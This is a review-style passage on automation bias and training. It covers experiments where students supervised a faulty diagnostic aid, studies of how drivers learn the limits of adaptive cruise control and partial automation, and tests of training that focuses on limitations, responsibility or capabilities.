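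They trained 88 engineering students in the simulation and divided them into four groups of 22. The aid gave two of the groups a false diagnosis of the first fault in the session, but not the other two. For all four groups, it then diagnosed either five faults correctly over half an hour or 20 over two hours, before giving a false diagnosis at the end. All the students expected a session of two and a half hours, so they could not guess when it would end. The table shows how many in each group accepted the final false diagnosis.

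| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students in the two groups without an earlier failure accepted the false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 in the two groups that had met one. The difference is statistically significant, but it would have missed the usual threshold if one more student in the second pair of groups had accepted the diagnosis.

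The early failure affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust ratings fell sharply, were still low after five correct diagnoses, and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. In the two longer sessions, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, and the gap lasted for the whole two hours. Measuring only trust would have given the false impression that the lesson was wearing off.

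The results gave much less support to the first feedback loop. Students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they did not check significantly less. They were also no more likely to accept the false diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones, making six errors after five correct diagnoses and three after 20. Two hours may be too short to show the effect, since a driver whose collision warning has worked for two years has had far more time to become careless.

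Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report again on the same 88 students and add a separate experiment on 56 others. In the separate experiment, students opened fewer readings as the session went on, but the ones they stopped opening were useful rather than essential. They kept opening about 93% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues reasonably interpret this as learning to check efficiently. Checking was less complete when it took more work. Students carried out nearly 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart.

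### Looking without seeing

Training needs to do more than get people to check a diagnosis, because about a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis in the missed-fault experiment had opened every reading that contradicted it.

The experiment with 56 students shows the same thing more clearly. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. One version gave a diagnosis, another also recommended steps, and the third carried out those steps once the student confirmed them. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the next one wrongly. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the false diagnosis, with no significant difference between the versions. Only one of the 14 without the aid got that fault wrong, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

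Eleven of the 18 had opened all the necessary readings before accepting the diagnosis. Students who caught the error differed from those who accepted the diagnosis in how long they spent on each reading. They slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, whereas those who accepted it spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right.

The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each of the 88 students had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was false, and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Six of the eleven students who accepted the diagnosis had not checked everything. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth knew what all the contradictory readings showed but accepted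 the diagnosis anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in their recall.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and attribute it to inattention, with the students still routinely checking the readings but no longer thinking about what they meant. Another explanation is that the three students saw, or afterwards remembered, what the aid had led them to expect, since the false diagnosis implied a normal flow of nitrogen. Manzey and colleagues think this kind of explanation is unlikely for the earlier experiment, because the students were thoroughly trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. That is evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but it does not rule out distorted memory in people who answered questions after making up their minds.

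On either explanation, a click log would make these students look as if they had weighed the evidence and overruled it. Only one of the five who had opened every reading clearly showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

An instructor who watches only whether trainees open the right displays would pass all five. The instructor would learn more by asking trainees what a reading shows and what it should show if the diagnosis were wrong, although the Berlin group did not test this as a form of training. It is also unclear whether meeting failures cures this kind of inattention, because only two of the 44 students who had met an earlier failure accepted the final diagnosis.

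### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to conflict with the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey, one of the review's two authors, took part in all the Berlin experiments. Two years after the review, he and his co-workers wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

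The two statements are compatible if "prevented" means "eliminated". After practice with misses, two students in eleven still overlooked a fault the aid had missed, and after an earlier false diagnosis, two in 44 still accepted another. If the review means that training has no useful effect, the experiments contradict it. Students who had met the relevant kind of failure made a fifth to a quarter as many errors as students who had only been warned. Those ratios are based on very small numbers, but they agree with the differences in checking, which are more reliable because they cover many faults per person.

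The experiments give more support to the review's claim about instructions. Every student had been told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, yet most of those in the missed-fault experiment accepted the false diagnosis. A warning can therefore fail to protect most people, even when they have just spent hours learning how to check. Because every group was warned, the experiments can't show whether the warning helped at all.

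The review also found that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". That fits the Berlin results if simple practice means more time with an aid that works. Students who went through 20 correct diagnoses became no better at checking, but practice that included a failure helped.

Other parts of training may matter as much. Among students who had never met a false diagnosis, 74% accepted their first one in the missed-fault experiment, 43% in the experiment with 56 students, and 20% in the one with 88. These differences are larger than the effect of an earlier failure within the 88-student experiment. Those 88 students had all passed a 45-minute test of managing faults by hand, on a separate day, before they were allowed to use the aid. Perhaps people who are good at the job without the aid are better at noticing when it is wrong. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed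 in other ways too, but it would be worth testing directly.

### Suspicion or better judgement

Manzey and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we cannot tell whether practice improved their judgement or only made them more suspicious. Two other results suggest that such rejections were rare. In the experiment with 56 students, those who had the aid ordered the right repair for almost every fault that it diagnosed correctly. Among the 88 students, those who had met an early failure took no longer to accept or reject a diagnosis than those who had not.

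The reason is probably that students who doubt a diagnosis in the simulation can open the readings, which settle the question. More suspicious students therefore check more often, and checking helps them tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones (a higher d'), much as looking again at the cells helped people judge Vicente and Matute's tissue images. The participants in He and colleagues' debugging experiment had no such readings to check, which may be why seeing more errors did not improve their judgement.

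The number of failures in training also matters. The debugging phase made the AI look much less accurate than it was. But the Berlin trainees saw the aid miss two faults in ten, and in the test it failed on three in 14, so training gave them a roughly accurate sense of how often it would fail. Real aids usually fail much less often. An instructor who wants trainees to see even one failure in an afternoon therefore has to exaggerate the failure rate, and should probably tell them so.

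### How long the lesson lasts

In the missed-fault experiment, the students met failures in training and took the test on the same day. In the experiment with 88 students, at most about two hours separated the first failure from the last. Neither experiment tested whether the lesson lasts even a few days, and failures at work may be months or years apart.

A later experiment left a week between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system. Its automatic repair function worked perfectly for some of them, misdiagnosed faults for others and missed faults for the rest. In the three-hour test, all of them faced both a misdiagnosis and a miss. Those who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when the system misdiagnosed a fault, as the Berlin results would predict. Overall, misdiagnoses led to many more errors than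 misses did. The differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test.

This supports the finding that practice with one kind of failure does not carry over to another. It also makes lasting distrust seem less of a danger, at least when the aid works well afterwards. It is not good evidence that protection against the practised kind of failure lasts a week, and even a week is a short time. Until someone tests longer intervals, the cautious course is to repeat the exercise, as airlines do when they bring pilots back to the simulator.

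The participants in the Berlin experiments were engineering students, mostly men in their twenties. Manzey and colleagues consider them fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. They may be similar in technical ability, but they had used the aid for only a few hours and had no habits to unlearn. In Mosier's study of professional pilots, the more experienced made more omission errors. One failure in a simulator might make less of an impression on someone who has watched the same system work for ten years.

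## What training changes in drivers: knowledge and takeovers

The engineering students in the Berlin experiments spent hours learning a system before they supervised it, but drivers usually get no such preparation. Researchers have studied what drivers learn from experience, what a short course adds, and whether drivers who know a system's limits take over when the car reaches one.

### Learning by driving

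Most of this research concerns three systems. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. Lane-keeping assistance steers the car back when it drifts towards the edge of its lane. Partial driving automation (Level 2) combines adaptive cruise control with continuous steering.

Drivers mostly learn about advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) by trial and error. In *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS Across Different Road Users*, a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity with ties to American motoring clubs, most respondents said they would rather learn this way than from videos or the owner's manual. Drivers also have few alternatives. For *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) visited dealerships and found that staff did not consistently teach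 buyers about automated features. They also compared manuals from 12 car makers, which gave limited guidance on when the systems may not work and gave different speeds at which adaptive cruise control becomes available.

Drivers learn more from experience about what a system does than about what it cannot do. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed 37 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Six times over six months, the owners answered 20 true-or-false questions and described how the system would behave in three scenes. One question was whether the system will correctly detect a motorcycle that is not in the centre of the lane (it may not). At the start, the owners scored 90% on what the system does but only 58% on its limits. Someone who guessed on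 the true-or-false questions and failed all three scenes would have scored about 40% on limits.

After six months, the score on limits had risen to 66%, a gain just short of statistical significance. Confidence rose more clearly, from 71% to 84%. Twelve of the 37 owners finished with a weak understanding but about 90% confidence. On average, their scores had fallen slightly since the start, while their confidence had risen by 18 points. Carney and colleagues grouped the owners by final score, which exaggerates how little the weak group learned, but the mismatch between knowledge and confidence at the end is real. In the AAA Foundation's survey, people with low knowledge and high confidence reported using these systems most often.

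Carney and colleagues then compared the new owners with two groups from an earlier study, one with a strong understanding of adaptive cruise control and one with a weak understanding. The owners scored between the two. The earlier study had created its groups by screening people as well as training them, so the comparison does not show that a short course teaches drivers more than six months of driving. AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) therefore attributes the strong group's knowledge only partly to a brief hands-on session.

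The same comparison gives some evidence that knowledge affects driving. In a simulator, drivers approached a slow motorcycle that the system did not detect. The strong group braked or steered sooner than the owners, but the two groups did not differ significantly in two other hazardous scenes. When Carney and colleagues pooled all three groups, people with higher test scores responded faster in all three scenes. But among the 27 owners who completed the simulator drive, test scores did not predict response times. With so few owners, the study could have missed a modest link. The pooled result could equally reflect other differences that screening and training may have created between the groups.

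Experience is a poor way to learn a system's limits, partly because drivers seldom encounter them. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 people with no experience of adaptive cruise control drive the same route ten times over two months. Carney and colleagues report that understanding improved steeply in the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, or about 185 kilometres. The drivers seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered themselves.

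A related simulator study, reported in Beggiato's thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, found the same kind of forgetting in drivers who had received correct information beforehand. At first, these drivers paid less attention to a side task when a known limit approached. As early as the second drive, however, they tended to forget limits that had never occurred. Drivers given no information about limits learned about each one only by running into it, and then trusted the system less.

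Drivers learn a system's behaviour faster when they are deliberately exposed to rare situations. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) gave drivers four simulator sessions about a week apart. Drivers who met rare situations as well as routine ones understood the system as well after one session as the others did after four. This fits the Berlin finding that practice with failures teaches more than practice without them, although the 2023 result concerns drivers' knowledge rather than their behaviour.

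### What a course adds

The fullest test of driver training so far is *Effects of Training Content and Approach* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), which reports two experiments for the AAA Foundation, each with 60 drivers. All the drivers learned about adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance and partial automation, and took the same knowledge test before and after the training. They then drove in a simulator, where they had to switch a system off when they judged that it had reached a limit, such as fog or faded lane markings.

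The first experiment varied the content of the training. All three groups of 20 watched a video on what each system does, how to turn it on and off, and where it may not work. One group received nothing more. Another also learned about drivers' failings, such as trusting the system too much or letting their attention wander. The third group got feedback on the first knowledge test. A computer marked their answers and showed them the correct ones, and the experimenter explained their mistakes.

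Averaged over the three systems, scores rose by about 11 percentage points in the group that saw only the video, 11 in the group that also saw material on drivers' failings and 19 in the group that received feedback. The second test repeated the questions from the first, and only the feedback group had seen the correct answers, so some of its advantage may come from remembering answers rather than understanding the systems better. Most of its advantage was on adaptive cruise control, where it also had more room to improve because it started at 62%, compared with 70% and 75% for the other groups.

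The extra knowledge did not help drivers in the simulator judge when to switch a system off. All three groups decided correctly in 68% to 72% of situations, with no significant difference between them. Drivers who had learned about their own failings did hold their lane more steadily.

A score of about 70% is also lower than the 75% a driver would have scored by taking over every time, since six of the eight scored situations called for the driver to intervene and two did not. Drivers made mistakes in both kinds of situation. More than half left adaptive cruise control on in a dark tunnel, and 42% did not let the partial automation handle a moderate motorway curve that was within its abilities. The published score combines the two kinds of situation, so readers cannot tell from it whether any training made drivers better at judging when to intervene or just more suspicious of the automation.

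Other features of the experiment also limit what the lack of an effect shows. Because every driver received some training, the experiment could not test whether training itself changes decisions. It found only that adding feedback and lessons on drivers' failings to the basic video had no detectable effect. With 160 scored decisions in each group, it could have missed a difference of about ten points. The researchers also programmed the systems to keep working beyond their supposed limits, so drivers who left adaptive cruise control on in the tunnel saw nothing go wrong. A few said afterwards that this was why they had not switched it off.

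The second experiment kept the content nearly the same and varied how people learned it. Half of the drivers trained on video, and half trained in a car on a one-mile test track. In each half, some drivers only watched a demonstration, while others practised. Those in the video half practised by answering questions about filmed scenes, and those on the track by driving the car. The table gives each group's average knowledge score over the three systems and its share of correct decisions in nine simulated situations. Each group had 15 drivers.

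| Training | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, demonstration | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Video, practice | 76% | 89% | 70% |
| Car, demonstration | 79% | 93% | 67% |
| Car, practice | 74% | 89% | 68% |

Each group gained about 14 points. Zhang, Kim and Brennan conclude that drivers learned more from training in the car than from video, but this difference appears only after they adjust for prior knowledge and for traits such as age and driving experience. The group that knew the most after training made the fewest correct decisions. The differences in decisions are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that drivers who learned more made better decisions.

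Whether drivers took over depended far more on the situation than on their training. In heavy traffic, 90% took over from adaptive cruise control. When a vehicle ahead hid a lane marking, only 17% switched off lane-keeping assistance, even though drivers had just scored about 90% on questions about that system. All nine situations called for a takeover this time, so a driver who switched off at the slightest doubt would have scored as well as an expert.

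Drivers who trained in the car practised on a track with a sharp curve and a roadworks zone. Zhang, Kim and Brennan tentatively suggest that such training helps in situations like those practised, and that video prepares drivers for a wider range. In the three simulated situations closest to the track, the drivers trained in the car decided correctly 65 times out of 90, and those trained on video 59 times. The whole difference came from a sharp curve under partial automation, where the car group decided correctly 29 times out of 30 and the video group 23 times. On a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control, the car group decided correctly 18 times and the video group 19, so practising a situation with a system did not reliably help drivers even when they met it again with the same system.

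Drivers crashed in 28 of the 540 simulated situations. Twelve crashes happened on the sharp curve with adaptive cruise control, mostly because drivers did not anticipate the curve or expected the system to slow down for it. Another eight happened in heavy traffic, the only situation where the researchers made adaptive cruise control fail. They scored 54 of the 60 drivers in that situation as deciding correctly, so at least two of the eight who crashed had made the correct decision but must have taken over too late.

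The earlier experiment by Zhang, Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave 36 middle-aged and older drivers either an owner's manual, a short illustrated summary on a tablet, or eight practice scenes in a simulator. Knowledge rose sharply in all three groups and had not significantly declined when the drivers returned within a week. On a real road, drivers who had read the summary switched the systems on about 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manual. The researchers call this safer engagement, but how often drivers switched the systems on does not show whether they used them in suitable places or took over when they should have.

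### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

In most of these tests, drivers had to recognise a limit before anything went wrong. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested what drivers do when something is visibly in the way. They ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers, who supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

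The researchers explicitly told the drivers about the system's limits and their responsibility as drivers, and reminders to supervise kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers can watch the road and still not understand that they need to intervene.

More drivers might have crashed without the instructions and reminders, so this result does not show that they are useless. The count also combines both obstacles, and a driver might knowingly run over a garbage bag. Still, the result is strong evidence that knowing the limits and watching the road are not enough to make a driver ready to take over. The researchers recommend automation that either does not depend on the driver or makes it unmistakable that the driver has to lead.

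### Practice with a warning that errs

Practice might work better than instruction if it includes the system's mistakes. In *Simulator Training With a Forward Collision Warning System*, Koustanaï, Cavallo and colleagues (2012) compared simulator practice with reading a manual. According to Zhang, Kim and Brennan's summary, the drivers who practised understood the system better, behaved more safely, trusted it more and had a lower workload.

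A conference paper on the same research, *Familiarization with a Forward Collision Warning on driving simulator* (Koustanaï, Mas and colleagues, 2010), describes a version with 29 drivers. Ten drove without the warning system. Twelve read a description of it, including some situations in which it stays silent, and then used it in the test. Seven read the same description and also had the system switched on during practice, when all 29 drove through the same scenes. For these seven, a parked car triggered no alarm, a hard-braking car triggered a useful one, and a gently slowing car was likely to trigger an unnecessary one.

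In the test, drivers had to search for a circle on a side screen, and each search began 1.5 seconds before a hazard. The seven drivers who had practised stayed farther behind the vehicle ahead and braked less sharply than those who had only read about the system. In a final emergency, when the vehicle ahead braked hard, none of the seven crashed, compared with 20% of those who had only read about the system and 40% of those driving without it.

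These collision figures are weak evidence that practice matters. If it made no difference, a result like none out of seven against two out of ten would occur about a third of the time. The published tests on following distance wrongly treat thousands of measurements from the same few drivers as independent.

The alarm also sounded correctly in the emergency, so the collisions do not show whether practice helps drivers notice a missing alarm. Another event, in which a car crossed at a junction while the system stayed silent, tested this better. The drivers who had read about the system and those who had also practised, taken as one group, eased off early more often than drivers without the system. Reading the description may have been enough to produce this difference.

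Koustanaï and colleagues suggest that practised drivers kept their distance because they had become less confident in their own driving. If so, practice made them more careful in general, which is useful whether or not the alarm works, but is a different skill from telling a good alarm from a bad one. Practice also did not stop drivers with the system from rushing to overtake a slow lorry. They pulled out about six seconds after the alarm began, compared with about 16 seconds for drivers without the system.

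### Why knowledge may not reach behaviour

A test question about a limit describes the situation and prompts the driver to say what the system will do. On the road, the driver has to notice the situation without a prompt, recognise it as one covered in the lesson, remember what follows and act in time. Drivers can fail at an early step, as the hidden lane marking shows. They knew that lane-keeping assistance needs visible markings, but few recognised that this limit applied when a vehicle covered a marking.

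Recall also takes time. In Zhang, Kim and Brennan's first experiment, drivers who correctly switched a system off took about ten seconds on average, during which a car at motorway speed travels some 300 metres. They faced no emergency, so they may not have hurried and may have been able to act faster. Still, the delay suggests that they were working out what to do instead of responding automatically.

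Drivers who see a danger can still brake too late because they expect the car to brake by itself. In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour is 120 metres from a stationary car when the vehicle between them pulls out of the way. Stopping takes about 60 metres of hard braking, so the braking has to begin within two seconds. If the driver needs one second to react, that leaves one second to see whether the car will brake by itself. Waiting seems natural if the car has slowed down every time it should have over the past half hour, but by the time it has clearly failed to brake, it is too late to stop.

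*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) offers a general theory that fits this account, in which drivers constantly predict what they are about to see and work to reduce the difference between prediction and reality. If so, a long run of reliable performance should shape a driver's predictions more than a sentence in a manual does. Victor and colleagues likewise attribute the crashes in their study to a mismatch between what drivers expected and what happened. But a driver who looks at an object doesn't necessarily take it in, just as the Berlin students misreported readings they had just opened. Some of the 21 drivers may have expected the car to brake, and others may have been slow to register the obstacle.

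Attention is a separate problem. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, found that most drivers anticipated hazards when driving manually, but that under partial automation drivers began responding later and with less time left before a collision. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Tesla's systems described similar lapses even though they knew what the car required of them. One recalled forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. Drifting attention cannot explain all the failures, though, because reminders in Victor and colleagues' experiments kept drivers' eyes on the road and some still crashed.

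These causes need different remedies. Drivers who fail to recognise a limit need to see many varied examples of it, which video can supply cheaply. Drivers who expect the car to handle the situation probably need to experience it failing. The drivers in the AAA Foundation's track training hardly had that experience, because they or the experimenter switched adaptive cruise control off before the sharp curve, and at the roadworks the most they saw of a limit was an icon blinking or changing colour. But the Berlin trainees had to deal with faults that their aid had missed or misdiagnosed, and they checked more carefully afterwards.

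I suspect this difference explains much of why the Berlin training changed behaviour and the track training did not detectably change it. I can't be sure, because the tasks were very different and the Berlin students had readings that could settle any doubt. A good test would let some drivers experience failures in a simulator while others only heard about them, then measure both needless and missed takeovers. A single lesson is unlikely to be enough to keep drivers' attention from drifting, and a system that monitors the driver may do more.

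### Whether drivers will take the training

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) examined what kind of training drivers would use voluntarily. After a workshop with experts, the researchers held four focus groups with owners of cars with partial automation. The owners wanted easy-to-use training that they could take at their own pace. They preferred to learn in the car but rejected the idea of a live demonstration, for example by dealership staff. However, a live demonstration in the car had produced the highest knowledge scores in Zhang, Kim and Brennan's second experiment.

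The researchers then asked people to drive an electric car along a 107-mile route and use its partial automation. They offered training but didn't tell anyone to take it. Every driver had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages that the car offered at set points on the route. More than 80% of those offered the messages completed most or all of them, and drivers were significantly more likely to report using the messages than the video or the flip-book.

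Ordinary drivers might be less diligent than people who know they are taking part in a study. The researchers also chose a quiet route and placed each message where the road was straight and no traffic was merging, conditions a car maker could not easily guarantee for every journey. They measured only whether drivers used the training, so it is still unknown whether the messages improved anyone's understanding or takeovers.

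## Teaching the system's limits or teaching the user's duty

Most lessons for drivers give a long list of situations in which a system may not work. For a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) prepared such a lesson for the 2021 Toyota Corolla. It covered 20 situations in which adaptive cruise control may not work and 21 for lane-keeping assistance. A driver who memorised all 41 would still have to recognise the right one at speed, perhaps months later. Manuals are also incomplete. The owners in DeGuzman's first study drove cars from 21 manufacturers, and the manuals of eight did not mention that adaptive cruise control has limited braking power.

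DeGuzman calls this approach limitation-focused training. The alternative, responsibility-focused training, teaches drivers that they must keep watching and remain in charge, without giving them a long list of limitations. DeGuzman and her supervisor, Birsen Donmez, studied the two approaches in a survey, an online experiment and a driving simulator.

### Whether knowing the limits changes reliance

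The survey covered 364 drivers in Canada and the United States. Of these, 102 owned or leased a car with at least one of the two systems, and 262 had never used either. The drivers answered up to 89 questions about what the systems can do and rated their trust in them.

Owners of cars with adaptive cruise control knew no more about its limits than people who had never used it, correctly answering 47% of questions on the subject compared with 46%. Owners were also no better at telling the system's real capabilities from false ones, but they were more inclined in general to say that it could cope, apparently because using it had made them more optimistic.

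Among people who had never used the systems, those who knew more trusted them less, but knowledge did not significantly predict trust among owners. In a follow-up survey, 43 owners and 150 non-owners rated how likely they would be to text, eat or do other things while using the systems. Those who trusted the systems more tended to give higher ratings, though among owners this link fell just short of significance. Knowledge did not improve the prediction in either group once trust was taken into account. DeGuzman concluded that it might be better to stop trying to teach drivers every limit.

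The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. Among owners, the estimated effect of knowledge on trust in adaptive cruise control was more than half as large as among non-owners, and the margin of error for owners includes the non-owners' figure. The analysis included only 94 owners of that system, so a real link could easily have gone undetected. The questions about texting also don't measure whether an owner who knows that the car may not respond to a stationary vehicle would brake for one.

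### Two eight-minute videos

DeGuzman then made a video for each approach and tested them online with 62 Canadian drivers, half of whom had used both systems at least five times. Both videos lasted about eight minutes and began by explaining what the systems do and how far their sensors reach. The limitation-focused video then went through the 41 situations. The responsibility-focused video showed only two, each played twice. In one, a driver looking at a phone collides with a slower car that cuts in. The second time, the driver is watching the road and brakes in time. In the other situation, a car drifts out of its lane where the markings are missing.

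Participants watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it, and again four to nine weeks later. For each clip, they described what they would do if they were using both systems. Only half of the clips required a takeover, so DeGuzman could calculate sensitivity (d') and response bias (c).

The two videos did not differ in their effect on sensitivity, which is the ability to tell which clips required a takeover. Drivers with no experience improved after either video, and the improvement lasted until the follow-up. Experienced drivers did not significantly improve. Everyone saw the same 16 clips three times and there was no untrained group, so the novices may have improved partly through practice, although nobody told them which answers were right.

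Both videos also made people readier to take over. The limitation-focused video had a stronger effect, leaving participants inclined to take over whether or not the clip required it, but the two groups no longer differed by the follow-up. The long list of limitations did not improve participants' ability to tell when they needed to take over any more than the short lesson did.

DeGuzman counts this extra suspicion as a drawback, because drivers who are put off may never use systems that could make them safer. After the limitation-focused video, seven of the 16 novices were less interested in using the systems, compared with about one in eight in each of the other groups. Two novices said they would not use them at all, and one complained of "just too many negative possibilities". DeGuzman found no significant link between interest and either training or experience, but did not test the combination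 of the two. A brief excess of caution may also be harmless, or even useful, since an unnecessary takeover usually has only minor consequences.

More worryingly, some drivers took the training as permission to relax. In interviews, two novices who had seen the long list said they would now feel more comfortable doing something else while driving, as long as none of the listed situations applied, and one compared such moments to a green light. Some drivers drew a similar conclusion from the other video, reasoning that the systems would do part of the work. Overall, 31% of the 62 participants said they would do fewer distracting things after training, and nine (15%) said they would do more.

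The reasons people gave for cutting down also suggest that each video taught some of what the other was meant to teach. In the responsibility-focused group, seven people mentioned the sensors' limited range and only three mentioned the driver's role. In the limitation-focused group, six mentioned the driver's role and four mentioned the number of limitations.

### Where drivers look

The third study measured behaviour in a driving simulator. Of the 40 drivers, 13 saw a limitation-focused video, 13 saw a responsibility-focused one and 14 had no training. All had an attention monitor, which showed a red icon after they had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. A tablet beside the dashboard offered a matching task, and drivers believed that a bonus depended on both their driving and their task score.

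Each driver faced eight events in which another vehicle braked or moved into the lane ahead. The system could handle four of them, and the driver had to act in the other four. Both videos mentioned vehicles changing lanes, but neither mentioned the sudden or heavy braking that caused the other events.

In the 20 seconds before the first sign of an event, the responsibility-focused group made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or more at the tablet than the untrained group, and 65% fewer than the limitation-focused group. Once the first signs appeared, it also spent more of its time looking at them than the limitation-focused group did. DeGuzman reports that drivers with responsibility-focused training took over sooner when a conflict was possible, and that limitation-focused training brought no comparable benefit.

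Each group had only 13 or 14 drivers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The reduction in long glances compared with the limitation-focused group could plausibly be anything from 4% to 87%. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of time they spent looking at the tablet before an event, or in how often they touched it. The responsibility-focused group seems to have avoided the longest glances without giving up the task. Since the first alert also appeared at three seconds, the video may have worked partly by making drivers more concerned to avoid the alerts. Its effect might be different in a car with no monitor.

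One result counts against the main argument for teaching duty, that it should help in situations the lessons did not list. After the first signs that a vehicle was about to change lanes, which the video had covered, the responsibility-focused group looked at the tablet less than the untrained group. It did not look at the tablet significantly less after the first signs of the braking events, which the video had not covered.

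Earlier takeovers also don't show that drivers were better at telling which events the system would mishandle. Drivers took over in 251 of about 290 events, including at least 91 that the system could have handled. They mostly intervened whether or not they had to, so an earlier takeover shows only that a driver was ready.

Every driver, trained or not, had also completed a practice drive in which the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. The study therefore compared two videos among people who had just experienced a failure. It cannot show how much either video would help a driver who had never seen the system fail.

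### Explaining how the system works

A lesson can also focus on how a system senses the road. A 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute compared this approach with teaching about the system's limitations and with a basic briefing. The 55 participants had never used partial driving automation (Level 2). Each heard one of three five-minute briefings and then supervised a simulated car on a motorway for 15 minutes, until the vehicle ahead braked harder than the system could match. The car then alerted the driver to take over.

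| Briefing | Drivers | Trust before briefing (0–100) | Trust after the drive | Median takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 2.7 s |
| Capability-focused | 15 | 50.7 | 64.0 | 2.1 s |
| Limitation-focused | 20 | 52.3 | 71.8 | 2.8 s |

Trust rose in all three groups, mostly after a few minutes of practice driving in which nothing went wrong. The briefings beforehand made no significant difference to the rise. Drivers whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, although the link was weak.

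Drivers who had learned how the cameras work took over about 0.6 seconds sooner than those who had learned the limits, a difference of 14 metres at the simulated speed of 80 kilometres an hour. They were not significantly faster than drivers with the basic briefing. They had also looked longer at the car's display earlier in the drive, which may have prepared them to respond to an alert. The car announced the emergency, so the experiment did not test whether drivers would notice a failure that the system had missed.

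The limitation-focused briefing emphasised rain, fog and other conditions that weaken the sensors, none of which occurred during the drive. The researchers suggest that drivers may have been waiting for such conditions instead of watching continuously. That would fit the two Canadian novices who took the absence of a listed limit as permission to rely on the system. This is a guess, because the researchers did not check how drivers had understood the briefing, and the limitation-focused group did not report significantly more mind-wandering than the others.

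The result in favour of capability-focused teaching is fragile. The capability-focused group was on average seven years younger than the limitation-focused group, and the published results list 21 takeover times for the limitation-focused group, which had 20 members. DeGuzman describes an earlier experiment by Boelhouwer and co-workers in which explaining the sensors and their ranges did not improve drivers' decisions about when they would need to take over.

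The basic briefing told drivers that the car could steer and control its speed, that they must monitor the road, and that they must take over when alerted. This is little more than a statement of duty, yet neither of the more detailed briefings led to significantly faster takeovers.

### Responsibility outside the car

In office work, users often have time to check an aid's recommendation and can easily find the evidence against it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both kinds of message in such a setting. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants' suitability. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognised. Participants could find these errors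 only by opening each applicant's page.

One group received basic instructions. Another also learned how the dashboard produced its ratings, that similar systems make errors, and that checking the ratings was essential. The third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

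| Added information | Detail pages opened, first job | Time on the most detailed level, second job | Suitable applicants chosen out of five (first job, second job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 15 s | 4.10, 4.46 |
| Errors | 15.2 | 32 s | 4.39, 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 18 s | 4.16, 4.19 |

People who had read about errors checked significantly more than the basic group on some measures, but people who had read about their responsibility did not. The responsibility group was still more likely to say they had checked because they felt responsible. This seems to be the reverse of DeGuzman's result. However, Kupfer and colleagues compared each message with the basic instructions, not with the other message, and the published averages for detail pages imply that the gap between the two message groups could be due to chance. The message about errors also described the system and told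 people to check all the relevant information, so it taught more than the fact that errors occur.

Neither message significantly improved the choices. The task was too easy to show much difference, since every group chose more than four suitable applicants out of five. People who checked more tended to choose better, but the group that had read about errors mainly became more confident, rating its own decisions higher than the basic group did.

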